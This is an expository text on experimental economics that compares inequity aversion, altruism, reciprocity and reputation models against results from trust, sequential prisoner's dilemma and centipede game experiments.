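Inequity aversion discourages passing in the doubling game because no outcome is equal. Suppose instead that passing at move 4 splits the existing $4 equally. A second mover who takes gets $3.20 and leaves $0.80, which Fehr and Schmidt's formula values at 3.20 − 2.40β. Passing is worth 2, with no penalty for inequality, so the second mover passes if β is greater than 1/2. The second mover's α doesn't affect this choice because neither outcome leaves them with less than the first mover.

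This ending reverses the roles of the two motives. Passing now moves $1.20 from one player to the other without increasing the total, so a linear altruist passes only if *w* is greater than 1. Someone with a *w* of 0.3, who would have passed at the end of the doubling game, takes here. A larger equal split lowers the thresholds for both types. At $2.40 each, they pass above a β of 1/3 or a *w* of 1/2, and above $3.20 each even a selfish player passes.

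At move 3, the first mover has to guess which kind of second mover they have met. Taking gives the first mover $1.60 and the second mover $0.40. If the first mover passes, they get $2 from an opponent who accepts the equal split, but only $0.80, against the opponent's $3.20, from one who takes. Let *q* be the chance of meeting an opponent who accepts the split. An inequity-averse first mover passes if

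*q* > (2 − 3β + 6α)/(3 + 6α)

A selfish first mover passes only if *q* is above 2/3. A first mover with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.3 needs *q* to be above 68%, and one with an α of 4 and a β of 0.6 needs it to be above 90%. Under Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions on α and β, no first mover passes unless *q* is above 5/9.

So an equal split at the end may fail to keep players in the game even if many of them want it. In Fehr and Schmidt's calibration, 40% of people have a β above 1/2 and would accept the split as second movers. If the first mover knows only this average, it is too low for anyone to pass at move 3, and the game again unravels to the first move. A pass at move 2 wouldn't reassure the first mover much, because a selfish second mover hoping to take $3.20 would also pass there. Inequity-averse players reach the equal split only if they expect enough others to want it. When Saponara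 and colleagues offer real players such an ending, the players may or may not expect this.

In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff. With the payoffs used earlier, a second mover who responds to cooperation by cooperating gives each player 3, while one who defects gets 5 and leaves the first mover with 0. An inequity-averse second mover therefore cooperates if 3 > 5 − 5β, that is, if β is above 0.4. If the first mover defects, the same second mover also defects, because cooperating would earn them less and put them behind the first mover.

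A linear altruist returns cooperation only if *w* is above 2/3, but cooperates with someone who has just defected if *w* is above 1/4, because doing so lowers the altruist's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4. An altruist with a *w* of 0.4 would therefore exploit a cooperator and help a defector, the reverse of how most people behave. The trust game also counts against linear altruism. The second mover gives up a dollar for each dollar returned, so a linear altruist with a *w* below 1 returns nothing. An inequity-averse second mover with a β above 1/2 who holds all $30 returns $15.

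A selfish first mover has a reason to cooperate if the second mover is inequity-averse and will cooperate only if the first mover does. Fehr and Schmidt therefore predict more cooperation from first movers in the sequential game than from players who choose simultaneously. When both choose at once, cooperation is an equilibrium only if both are sufficiently averse to being ahead. They cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than simultaneous players, and second movers frequently cooperated in return. This is a success for the model, although a second mover who wanted to reward kindness would behave the same way.

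### Passing kindness to a third person

The calculations suggest that fear of ending up behind may stop people from starting a chain of cooperation, even if they would willingly complete one. Chuan and Zhang (2025), in *Pay it forward*, tested a similar idea with 403 people online. In their three-player games, a player can keep a chip worth $1 or give it, without being repaid, to the next player, for whom it becomes two chips.

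In the control game, only the middle player chooses. The three players start with 2, 3 and 0 chips, and if the middle player gives, all three end with 2. In the other two games they start with 3, 1 and 0. If the first player gives a chip, they hold 2, 3 and 0, so the middle player faces the same choice between payoffs as in the control game, but now because the first player was kind. In one of these games the middle player can give only after receiving a gift, while in the other they can give whether or not they received one.

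Middle players gave 44.7% of the time in the control game and 53.1% or 54.1% of the time after receiving a gift. Since the payoffs were the same, neither altruism nor inequity aversion can explain the increase. Chuan and Zhang attribute it to indirect reciprocity, a willingness to repay one person's kindness by being kind to another. When the first player had kept the chip, 23.3% of middle players still gave, although this left the three players with 3, 0 and 2 chips. In Chuan and Zhang's model, only altruism explains giving that leaves the giver with the least.

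First players, whose gift might encourage a second one, gave less often (40.2% and 39.0%) than the middle players in the control game (44.7%). Altruism predicts the opposite, because an early gift can help two people. Chuan and Zhang attribute the difference to inequity aversion. A middle player can make everyone equal with certainty, while a first player who gives may end up with less than a middle player who keeps. They conclude that altruism and indirect reciprocity help kindness spread, while inequity aversion makes people reluctant to start it.

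The α part of inequity aversion discourages the first player from giving, since a dislike of being ahead favours giving. If 53% of middle players pass a gift on, the formulas imply that α must be more than about 2.3 times the altruism weight before a person is less willing to give as a first player than as a middle player in the control game.

The evidence for altruism and reciprocity is much stronger than the evidence for inequity aversion. Chuan and Zhang's full model is consistent with the choices of 90% of participants. That figure falls to 30% without altruism and 70% without reciprocity, but only to 88% without inequity aversion. The case for inequity aversion rests mainly on a gap of about five percentage points, and models that include inequity aversion can predict a gap in either direction, depending on their parameters. Everyone also played the control game first, so the gap might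 reflect a decline in giving over the session. A general decline is less likely, though, because middle players who had received a gift gave more in the later games.

### Envy can help if players can punish

A dislike of being behind can hinder or help cooperation, depending on whether players can punish each other. Fehr and Schmidt show that when people contribute to a common fund, a higher α makes cooperation harder to sustain, because contributors mind more when others free-ride. If contributors can pay to punish free riders, a higher α helps cooperation. A contributor with a high α will pay to reduce a free rider's earnings, and the threat can persuade even selfish players to contribute. In a centipede game, a player can't punish an opponent who has taken, because taking ends the game.

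Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, found a similar division in groups of five computer agents that learned by trial and error. They added Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties to the agents' rewards in games lasting many steps. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste, the penalty for being ahead led two of the five agents to clean regularly, while the penalty for being behind didn't help. In Harvest, where picking too fast destroys the supply, the penalty for being behind helped more. Even one agent with this penalty could restrain the others by fining them, although the fines wasted much of what the group gained. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that agents who minded being ahead were easy to exploit, so most of the group had to share the trait. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*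 (2026) reports that agents with one version of inequity aversion earned nothing in Cleanup when they had no memory and saw only part of the map, because they misjudged who was ahead. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) reports that when apples were worth more to some agents than to others, modified versions of the penalties led to higher returns and more sustainable picking in Harvest than the original penalties did.

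## Do last movers give up money when nothing can come back to them?

No one chooses after the last mover, so a last mover who accepts a lower payoff either cares about something besides their own money or has made a mistake. Few pairs reach the last move of a centipede game. The sequential prisoner's dilemma and the trust game provide more evidence because the last move comes after only one earlier choice.

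### When does a second mover return cooperation?

Let *R* be the payoff to each player if both cooperate and *P* the payoff to each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

These symbols generalize the earlier conditions, which covered only one set of payoffs. A linear altruist returns cooperation if *R* + *wR* > *T* + *wS*, and an inequity-averse player does so if *R* > *T* − β(*T* − *S*). The table gives the resulting thresholds and those for cooperating after a defection.

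| Second mover | Returns cooperation if | Cooperates with a defector if |
|---|---|---|
| Linear altruist | *w* > (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) | *w* > (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *P*) |
| Inequity averse | β > (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*) | Never |

*Preferences and beliefs in a sequential social dilemma* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2014) uses a game with *T* = 17, *R* = 14, *P* = 10 and *S* = 7. Returning cooperation costs the second mover 3 and gives the first mover 7, so a linear altruist will do it only if *w* is above 3/7 (about 0.43), and an inequity-averse player only if β is above 0.3.

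In their version, the game ends with 10 each if the first mover defects. If the second mover could still respond, with the same four payoffs, a linear altruist would need a *w* above 3/7 to cooperate with a defector, the same threshold as for cooperating with a cooperator. Altruists would therefore cooperate with everyone or with nobody. For a linear altruist to cooperate only with cooperators, the loss from cooperating with a defector (*P* − *S*) must be larger than the gain from defecting on a cooperator (*T* − *R*).

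### What second movers do

Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied the payoffs, repeated the game, and ran it in Britain and the United States. The first mover's choice affected cooperation more than anything else they examined. They concluded that people were reciprocating rather than being unconditionally altruistic.

Other experiments support this. In a 2011 version of their paper, Blanco and colleagues list three experiments, including Clark and Sefton's, in which second movers could respond to a defection. Second movers defected in 94%, 95% and 96% of those cases. Linear altruism has trouble explaining these rates, since anyone altruistic enough to return cooperation should often help defectors too.

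Second movers often cooperate with cooperators but hardly ever with defectors, which is also evidence against mistakes as the main explanation. With payoffs of 17, 14, 10 and 7, cooperating costs the second mover 3 whatever the first mover did. If the rate of mistakes depends on their cost, selfish players would therefore cooperate equally often with cooperators and defectors.

Clark and Sefton also found that people returned cooperation less often when it cost them more. Both models of preferences predict this. If *T* rose from 17 to 18, the altruist's threshold would rise from 0.43 to 0.57 and the inequity-averse player's from 0.30 to 0.36. But a model of selfish players who make mistakes predicts the same pattern, so sensitivity to cost can't distinguish other-regarding preferences from mistakes.

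Cooperation also fell as people repeated the game. First movers might have learned that others often defect. Second movers see the other player's choice before making their own, so fixed preferences over payoffs give them no reason to change. If second movers became less cooperative with experience, they may have made fewer mistakes or become less generous after other players exploited them.

Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007) tested Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory of reciprocity in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*. They asked people in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game what they expected of each other, and checked whether their choices fitted those expectations. Second movers behaved as the theory predicts. About 80% of first movers made choices that were best for their own earnings, consistent with reciprocity, or both. The other 20% were almost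 always kinder than the theory predicts.

### The same people in both roles

Observing the same people in both roles can help show whether first movers cooperate out of kindness or because they expect the second mover to cooperate in return. In several experiments, people who returned cooperation as second movers were also more likely to cooperate as first movers, although leading models predict the opposite.

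In the game used by Blanco and colleagues, let *q* be the first mover's estimate of the chance that the second mover will return cooperation. A selfish first mover expects 14*q* + 7(1 − *q*) from cooperating and gets 10 from defecting, so cooperates if *q* is above 3/7, or 43%. An inequity-averse first mover also dislikes the possibility of ending up 10 behind, and cooperates only if

*q* > (3 + 10α)/(7 + 10α)

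An inequity-averse player returns cooperation only if their β is above 0.3. Fehr and Schmidt require α to be at least as large as β, so that player's α is also above 0.3, and they cooperate as a first mover only if *q* is above 60%. If everyone put *q* at 50%, selfish people would cooperate as first movers, while the inequity-averse people who return cooperation would not. Blanco and colleagues note that Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model also predicts a negative relationship between cooperating first and returning cooperation, if people's beliefs don't vary with their preferences.

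That condition may not hold. Psychologists have long found that people expect others to behave as they do themselves, which is called the consensus effect. This can be rational. Suppose someone initially thinks every possible rate of returned cooperation is equally likely, and treats their own choice as a single observation. They should then estimate the rate at 2/3 if they return cooperation and 1/3 if they don't. Only the first estimate is above 43%, so someone who returns cooperation should also cooperate as a first mover, even if they get no satisfaction from doing so.

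Preferences could affect first moves directly or through beliefs. People who like returning cooperation may also like offering it, or they may expect others to be like them and so think their cooperation is more likely to be returned.

Blanco and colleagues designed an experiment with 160 people to separate these effects. Everyone chose first as a second mover and then as a first mover, playing the game only once and not knowing which role would count. The experiment had three versions:

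- **Baseline (40 people).** Participants made the two choices without being asked what they expected second movers to do.
- **Stated beliefs (60 people).** Between the two choices, participants guessed how many of the nine others in their session had returned cooperation. An exact guess earned 15 units, a guess that was off by three earned 13.3, and a guess that was off by nine earned nothing.
- **True number (60 people).** Before choosing as first movers, participants learned how many of the nine others had returned cooperation. A selfish first mover should cooperate if the number is four or more.

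People who returned cooperation expected more of it from others, and most participants chose the first move that paid best given what they expected. Beliefs therefore accounted for most of the relationship between participants' first and second moves. But even when participants knew how many others had returned cooperation, their own second moves helped predict their first moves, which Blanco and colleagues interpret as a direct effect of preferences.

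This direct effect may be smaller than it looks. In pilot sessions, telling people the true number had no significant effect on how often they cooperated as first movers, so the experimenters added spoken explanations of why the number mattered. If some participants still relied on their own guesses, beliefs would account for part of the apparent direct effect.

Dhaene and Bouckaert found that beliefs in their prisoner's dilemma were unbiased. There could still be a consensus effect, because cooperators' optimism and defectors' pessimism can cancel out on average.

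The consensus effect could matter in a centipede game too. Someone generous enough to pass at the last move might pass at move 1 mainly because they expect the other player to be equally generous.

### Subtracting plain giving from the trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the original trust experiment in 1995. Both players started with $10, and first movers sent $5.16 on average and got $4.66 back. Many economists took such results as evidence of trust and reciprocity. Cox (2000) objected in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* that some first movers might send money without expecting any back, and some second movers might give money even to a person who had done nothing for them.

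To measure these motives, Cox gave different groups of people three different games:

- **Trust game.** Both players choose, as in the original experiment.
- **No-return game.** The first mover can send money, which the experimenter triples, but the second mover can't return any. If first movers send more in the trust game than here, Cox counts the difference as trust.
- **No-choice game.** The second mover can give money to a first mover who has made no decision. Each pair starts with the amounts that a pair in the trust game had after the first mover's choice. If a first mover there sent $6, for example, a pair here starts with $4 for the first mover and $28 for the second. If second movers return more in the trust game than they give here, Cox counts the difference as reciprocity.

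Participants in the no-choice game didn't know that other people's decisions had determined their starting amounts. Everyone collected their earnings in sealed envelopes from lettered mailboxes, so neither the experimenters nor the other participants could find out who had given what.

| Game | Average sent by first movers | Average returned or given by second movers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | $6.00 | $7.17 |
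| No-return game | $5.81 | Not possible |
| No-choice game | No decision | $5.10 |

First movers sent only $0.19 more when they could get something back, so Cox found no evidence of trust. Second movers returned $2.07 more to people who had chosen to send them money than to people who had no choice. Relative to the amount sent, they returned $1.17 more in the trust game and gave $1.23 less in the no-choice game. The difference of $2.40 is a third of the $7.17 they returned. Cox attributed this third to reciprocity and the rest to other-regarding preferences that don't depend on what the first mover did. The evidence for reciprocity was mixed, because the difference in averages was statistically significant but the full distributions did not differ significantly.

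Cox's better-known experiment, published in 2004, found both trust and reciprocity. According to EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, 26 of 32 first movers sent something in the trust game, and 13 of them sent the full $10. In the no-return game, 19 of 30 first movers sent something. In the no-choice game, 13 of 32 second movers gave something.

The results of the two control games are hard to explain with one simple motive. In the no-return game, both players start with $10, and a first mover who sends a dollar ends up with $9 while the other player has $13. An inequity-averse player sends nothing, while a linear altruist with a *w* above 1/3 sends everything. In the no-choice game, as for second movers in the trust game, a linear altruist with a *w* below 1 instead gives nothing, while an inequity-averse player with a β above 1/2 makes the payoffs equal.

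Different people played the two games, so the giving in each could come from different kinds of people. Charness and Rabin's social-welfare preferences also allow the same person to give in both games, but only if that person puts a high weight on social welfare. A player with an *m* of 0.8 and a *d* of 0.5 would give in both.

The simplest formulas don't account for all the individual amounts. EconPort's *Dictator Controls for Investment Game* reports how much 13 second movers returned after receiving $30 in the trust game. Four kept everything, which left them with $40 and the first mover with nothing. Three returned $20, which left both players with $20. The others returned $1, $6, $9, $10 or $17. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts a return of either nothing or $20. Ockenfels and Bolton's example formula allows returns in between, because it barely penalises small departures from equality.

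### Does the reciprocity result hold up?

Later experiments have supported Cox's 2004 finding about trust more consistently than his finding about reciprocity. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the three games online with stakes of $1 instead of $10. First movers sent clearly more in the trust game (62 cents on average) than in the no-return game (36 cents). Second movers returned 63 cents in the trust game and gave 54 cents in the no-choice game, but this difference was not significant.

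With about 30 pairs in each game, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 9-cent difference has a standard error of about 14 cents, so the data are compatible with no reciprocity or with a proportional effect as large as the one in Cox's 2000 data. Mayo and colleagues found weak evidence of reciprocity when they adjusted for how long second movers had waited and how quickly they decided.

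*How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among Americans recruited online. First movers again sent less when nothing could come back to them. Second movers who had received money automatically didn't give significantly less than those whose partners had chosen to send it.

Reciprocity is difficult to isolate because a larger gift both shows the second mover more kindness and puts them further ahead of the first mover. *Trust and reciprocity* (Di Bartolomeo and Papa, 2015) used the strategy method to account for the inequality that second movers faced, and then found evidence of reciprocity.

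Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, criticised the subtraction for assuming that the motives add up. Suppose a second mover wants both to equalise payoffs and to repay kindness. If they would give $20 to make the payoffs equal in the no-choice game and return $20 in the trust game, the subtraction puts their reciprocity at zero. Yet the wish to repay kindness might have been enough on its own to make them return the money.

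Researchers also disagree about how much altruism contributes to first moves. In *Verified Trust*, Brülhart and Usunier (2008) compared how much first movers sent to rich and poor second movers and concluded that altruism was at most a secondary motive. The comparison can detect altruism that responds to need, but it would miss linear altruism, because a linear altruist values a dollar equally whether the recipient is rich or poor.

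### Guilt, confusion and what one choice can show

Second movers might return money because they would feel guilty about disappointing the first mover. In some trust and dictator games, people who thought the other player expected more did give more. But the consensus effect could also explain this, since generous people may assume that others expect generosity. Blanco and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which Tore Ellingsen and colleagues told people what the other player actually expected. The relationship between expectations and giving almost disappeared, which suggests that guilt had little effect on how much people gave.

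Confusion is harder to rule out. Mayo and colleagues paid participants to answer ten questions about the instructions. Controlling for the number of correct answers hardly changed their estimates for second movers. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) presented the trust game in different ways and used a questionnaire to prompt strategic thinking. To their surprise, first movers didn't send any less. These results make it less likely that people cooperate only because they misunderstand the game, although someone who understands it could still make an occasional mistake.

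One generous choice by a last mover therefore has several possible explanations. A second mover who accepts 14 each instead of taking 17 might have a *w* above 0.43, a β above 0.3, a wish to repay the first mover, or no deliberate reason. More choices by the same person would narrow this down. Helping someone who has just defected would suggest altruism, and sharing a lead with someone who had no decision to make would suggest inequity aversion. Someone who gives only after the other player has chosen to be kind is probably reciprocating. Cox's comparisons can't classify people this way because each person made decisions in only one of the three games.

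## Can a few altruists make selfish players cooperate?

If some last movers give up money, a selfish player who might be facing one has a reason to pass early, as an altruist would, and try to take a larger pile later. McKelvey and Palfrey used this idea to explain the first centipede experiment. In their model, one altruist in every twenty players is enough to change how selfish players begin the game.

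### The first centipede experiment

According to Engineering & Science, McKelvey and Palfrey ran seven sessions with 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College. Each session had 18 or 20 people. They stayed in the role of first or second mover and changed partners after every game. Some played the four-move doubling game. Others played a six-move version with two more doublings, in which a first mover could win $25.60 if nobody took. A third group played the four-move game with all amounts quadrupled.

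Someone who took at the first opportunity in ten ordinary four-move games would have earned $7, including $3 for turning up. One participant earned $75 in less than an hour.

Players passed at every move in only 23 of the 662 games. The table covers the two versions with ordinary stakes, which had 281 games each.

| Move | Takes in the four-move game | Takes in the six-move game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 281 (7%) | 2 of 281 (1%) |
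| 2 | 100 of 261 (38%) | 18 of 279 (6%) |
| 3 | 104 of 161 (65%) | 56 of 261 (21%) |
| 4 | 43 of 57 (75%) | 108 of 205 (53%) |
| 5 | – | 71 of 97 (73%) |
| 6 | – | 22 of 26 (85%) |

Players took more often as the end approached, and they kept passing for longer when the end was further away. Both patterns would make sense if selfish players were imitating altruists before taking.

### How imitation works

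In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, a small share of players are altruists who always pass, as a linear altruist with a weight above 2/7 would. Everyone else cares only about their own money. Players know how common altruists are but not whether their partner is one, and they revise their guess after each pass. Kreps and Wilson studied this kind of reputation-building.

Suppose 5% of players are altruists, nobody makes mistakes, and the game has four moves. At move 4, a selfish second mover takes and an altruist passes. At move 3, a selfish first mover should therefore pass only if the chance that the second mover is an altruist is above the usual threshold of 1/7, or about 14%. That chance starts at 5%, so the first mover's choice depends on how much the second mover's pass at move 2 raises it.

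Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. If a share *s* of selfish second movers pass at move 2, then

chance of an altruist after a pass = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95*s*)

If every selfish second mover passed at move 2, *s* would be 1 and the chance that a second mover who passed was an altruist would stay at 5%. First movers would then take at move 3, and the selfish second movers would regret having passed. If no selfish second mover passed, only altruists would, so first movers would always pass at move 3. A selfish second mover could then profit by passing at move 2 and taking $3.20 at move 4.

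Neither situation is stable. The equilibrium lies between them, where the chance is exactly 1/7 and a selfish first mover is indifferent between taking and passing. Out of 100 second movers, the 5 altruists and about 30 of the 95 selfish players pass, so one in seven of those who pass is an altruist.

Similarly, one first mover in seven has to pass at move 3, because only then is a selfish second mover equally willing to take or pass at move 2. Out of 100 first movers, the 5 altruists and about 9 of the selfish players pass.

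At move 1, the first mover faces a 35% chance that the second mover will pass. Taking at once pays $0.40. Passing leads to $0.20 if the second mover takes, and to $1.60 if the second mover passes and the first mover takes at move 3. Passing therefore pays 0.65 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 1.60 = $0.69 on average, so every selfish first mover passes. Any share of altruists above 1/49, or about 2%, is enough for this result, because passes at move 2 are seven times as common as altruists and the first mover needs only a 1-in-7 chance of a pass.

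In the six-move game, the same 5% leads everyone to pass at each of the first three moves. The rates of taking at the last three moves are 65%, 86% and 86%, the same as in the last three moves of the shorter game. The two extra moves only give people longer to imitate altruists before anyone starts taking.

The selfish players are responding to what they believe about altruists. If they all believed that 5% of people were altruists when none were, they would begin the game in the same way, and only the passes at the last move would disappear. The experiment does seem to have included a few altruists, since nine of the 138 participants (about 6.5%, close to the share in the model) passed every time, while only one took every time. But a participant whose partners kept taking early could have passed every time without giving up much money.

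### How much of the fit comes from mistakes?

Imitation alone can't explain all the data. With 5% altruists and no mistakes, the model predicts that nobody takes at the first three moves of the six-move game, but 76 of the 281 games ended there. In the four-move game, it predicts too much taking after the first move. Assuming 9% altruists would fix the prediction for move 2, but the model would still predict an 86% chance of taking at moves 3 and 4.

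McKelvey and Palfrey therefore added two kinds of error to their model. Errors in action occur when players press the wrong key, lose track of the turn or try something out. Errors in belief occur when players overestimate or underestimate how common altruists are. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010) report in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games* that the estimated share of altruists was about 5%, and that both kinds of error significantly improved the fit.

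In 1998, McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the same data with quantal response equilibrium, once with selfish players only and once with some altruists added, which makes it easier to separate the effects of altruists and mistakes. The table shows rates of taking based on the corrected estimates in their 2015 erratum to *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, alongside those from the error-free calculation above.

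| Game and move | Observed | 5% altruists, no mistakes | Mistakes only | Mistakes and altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-move, 1 | 7% | 0% | 25% | 9% |
| Four-move, 2 | 38% | 65% | 32% | 31% |
| Four-move, 3 | 65% | 86% | 68% | 78% |
| Four-move, 4 | 75% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Six-move, 1 | 1% | 0% | 24% | 3% |
| Six-move, 2 | 6% | 0% | 25% | 6% |
| Six-move, 3 | 21% | 0% | 24% | 9% |
| Six-move, 4 | 53% | 65% | 48% | 54% |
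| Six-move, 5 | 73% | 86% | 84% | 87% |
| Six-move, 6 | 85% | 86% | 98% | 93% |

Log-likelihood measures how probable the observed choices are under each model. With the sign reversed, lower numbers are better. A model in which players toss a coin at every move scores 527 in the four-move game. A model with only mistakes scores 425, and adding altruists lowers this to 403. In the six-move game, the scores are 797, 534 and 454. Mistakes therefore account for about four-fifths of the improvement over coin-tossing in both games, but this share includes any improvement that altruists could have explained equally well, because mistakes are added to the model first.

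Altruists matter most at the start of the game. A model with only mistakes predicts that 24% of first movers will take immediately in the six-move game, but only 1% did. Adding 3% altruists lowers the prediction to 3%, because selfish players then have a strong reason to imitate them by passing early. This is good evidence that early passing is mostly deliberate, but weaker evidence that players have altruists in mind, since any other reason to expect the other player to pass would have the same effect.

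The last move is a problem for both versions. In the four-move game, 25% of the second movers who reached it passed (14 of 57), while the model with 4% altruists predicts 6%. A higher share of altruists would fit the last move better but would also give selfish players more reason to pass earlier. *An Experimental Study of Constant-Sum Centipede Games* (Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) found people passing even when the total payoff never grew, which is a further problem for the altruist explanation.

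### Repeating the experiment

Players took earlier as they gained experience, which they would have had no reason to do if they had known from the start how common altruists were. Kawagoe and Takizawa looked only at the first game each person played and found that nobody took at move 1 in either version. The most common ending was at move 3 of the four-move game (38%) and move 5 of the six-move game (34%). In the second half of the four-move sessions, 49% of second movers took at move 2, compared with 38% across all rounds. Players may have discovered that altruists were rarer than they had thought, or started to make fewer mistakes.

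Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, reran the original design. Over ten rounds, play moved towards taking at the first move somewhat faster than it had originally. That supports the basic pattern but makes the early cooperation look less durable. A dollar also bought less by then, and ExCEN, an experimental economics centre, has posted instructions online that include a version with the original dollar amounts and one adjusted for inflation.

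Cox and James then changed the game in small steps. When the player who didn't take got nothing, games ended sooner. The reputation model predicts a large effect in this direction. Under this rule, a selfish player who passes risks ending up with nothing instead of half of what taking would have paid, so passing is worthwhile only if the other player has at least a 1-in-4 chance of passing next, up from 1 in 7. In the four-move game with 5% altruists and no mistakes, second movers will pass at move 2 only if at least a quarter of the first movers still in the game are altruists. So at most 20% of first movers can pass at move 1. The other 80% take immediately, whereas in the original game none do.

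Fewer people would also be generous enough to pass for the other player's sake, because the altruism weight needed to pass to someone who will take rises from 2/7 to 1/2. But selfish players who make mistakes would also stop sooner, since they would lose more by passing to an opponent who takes.

Higher stakes also made games end sooner, which is harder for the reputation model to explain because multiplying every payoff by four doesn't change any of its thresholds. EconPort reports that in McKelvey and Palfrey's high-stakes games, 15% of first movers took at once, compared with 7% at ordinary stakes. With only 100 high-stakes games, this would be weak evidence alone, but Cox and James found the same thing. Quantal response models can explain it, because in them players make a mistake less often when it costs them more.

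Cox and James found that the game's presentation mattered much less. A ten-second timer with a default move had at most a subtle effect, and showing players the game as a clock rather than a tree made little difference.

### Taking the altruists from another game

McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the share of altruists from the same behaviour they were trying to explain. Levine tried to avoid this by estimating most of his model from ultimatum bargaining. In his model, each player has a fixed coefficient of altruism or spite and cares more about an opponent who seems altruistic.

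Levine's data came from an experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. He used only the tenth and final round, when people had had time to learn, and sorted 130 proposals for dividing $10 into three groups. He assumed that each group came from a different type of person.

| Type | Share of players | Demand for self | Demands accepted | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28% | $5 | 100% | 2/7 (from the centipede game) |
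| Normal | 52% | $6 | 82% | −0.22 |
| Spiteful | 20% | $7 | 65% | −0.90 |

The rejections narrow the spitefulness of the lower two types to a range of values, and Levine says he chose these "somewhat arbitrarily" from the middle of it. He set λ, which controls how much the opponent's character matters, at 0.45. "Normal" players in this model are mildly spiteful and would give up a little of their own money to stop the other player from getting a lot.

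The altruists' coefficient of altruism could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90 and still fit the ultimatum game data. Levine set this last number using the final move of McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game. In the second half of the sessions, 18% of second movers who reached that move passed. This is less than the share of altruists in the population, so some altruists must have taken while others passed. If all altruists are alike, they must be indifferent between taking and passing, which requires a weight of 2/7 on the other player's payoff.

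That weight applies only because the first mover passed at move 3. In Levine's analysis, only an altruist would do that, so two altruists are facing each other at move 4. An altruist who knew that the first mover was a normal type would have a weight of only 0.13, and would take. Passing in this model therefore makes the opponent more optimistic about later passes, as in McKelvey and Palfrey's model, and also makes an altruistic opponent more generous.

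Levine then checked whether the three types would have wanted to make the earlier moves that people made. At move 3, a normal first mover faces an altruist with probability 0.28/0.51, or 55%, because 51% of second movers passed at move 2, including all the altruists. The first mover gives this opponent's money a weight of −0.13, so taking is worth 1.60 − 0.13 × 0.40 = 1.55.

Passing gives the first mover an 18% chance of $6.40 and an 82% chance of $0.80. After allowing for what the opponent gets, Levine values these outcomes at 6.31 and 0.33, for an average of 1.40. Taking is worth more than that to a normal first mover, so he takes. An altruistic first mover passes. The observed 25% of passes at this move is close to the 28% of altruists in the model.

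At move 2, a normal second mover should value passing at 0.85 and taking at 0.76. This prediction is slightly off, because more than half of the normal second movers would have to take to produce the observed rate of taking. At move 1, even a spiteful first mover should value passing (0.49) more than taking (0.33), and 92% of first movers did pass.

### What the 1.5 cents measures

To summarise the fit, Levine calculated how much players lost by not making the best choice, given how others behaved. Under his model the average loss is about 1.5 cents per player per game. If everyone wanted only money, it is about 14.5 cents. (The losses and frequencies in Levine's own table give about 2.2 cents for his model, but the gap remains large.)

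The 14.5-cent loss comes entirely from people who took at moves 1, 2 and 3. Levine left out the money that second movers gave away by passing at the last move, since he had used those passes to set the altruists' coefficient. With 18% of second movers passing at the last move, a first mover who wanted only money would expect about $1.81 from passing at move 3, against $1.60 from taking, yet three-quarters of first movers took at that move.

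So selfish players who accurately predicted others' play would have passed more often than these students did. The few people who pass at the end are enough to make earlier passing profitable. Levine's model mainly adds an explanation of why people stop, which relies on mild spite among the majority. Caution, or pessimism about other players, could also make people stop.

Levine calls the centipede calculation a genuine test because he had no free parameters left to adjust for the early moves. He is right that the types and their shares came from different people playing a different game, which is an advantage over McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate. But the test isn't fully independent, because he takes the observed rates of passing as given and checks whether each type's choice was sensible in response. That is easier than predicting the whole course of play from the ultimatum data. The 18%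 figure is also fragile, because Levine's percentages imply that only about 17 of these games reached the last move, and that the player passed in about three of them. He also didn't try the estimates on the six-move game, which would have been an obvious further check.

He did test them on an experiment by Mark Isaac and James Walker in which people contributed to a common fund. For four versions of the game, the model predicts contributions of 0%, 0%, 28% and 28% of what people have. The actual contributions in the final round were 0%, 7%, 29% and 24%. This is encouraging, but most contributors gave only part of their money, while the model predicts that each person gives everything or nothing.

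Levine's model fits other games less well. He acknowledges that it predicts no giving in dictator games, where one person decides whether to hand over money, and that another public goods experiment found much less spite than he expected. In Cox's no-return game, sending money requires a weight above 1/3, so none of Levine's altruists would send anything, but most first movers in Cox's 2004 experiment did.

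### Caution instead of spite

If most people take when passing would pay more on average, they may just dislike not knowing how likely the other player is to pass, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose a selfish player thinks this chance is somewhere between 5% and 35%. A player who goes by the midpoint, 20%, will pass because it is above the 1-in-7 threshold, but one who assumes the worst, 5%, will take.

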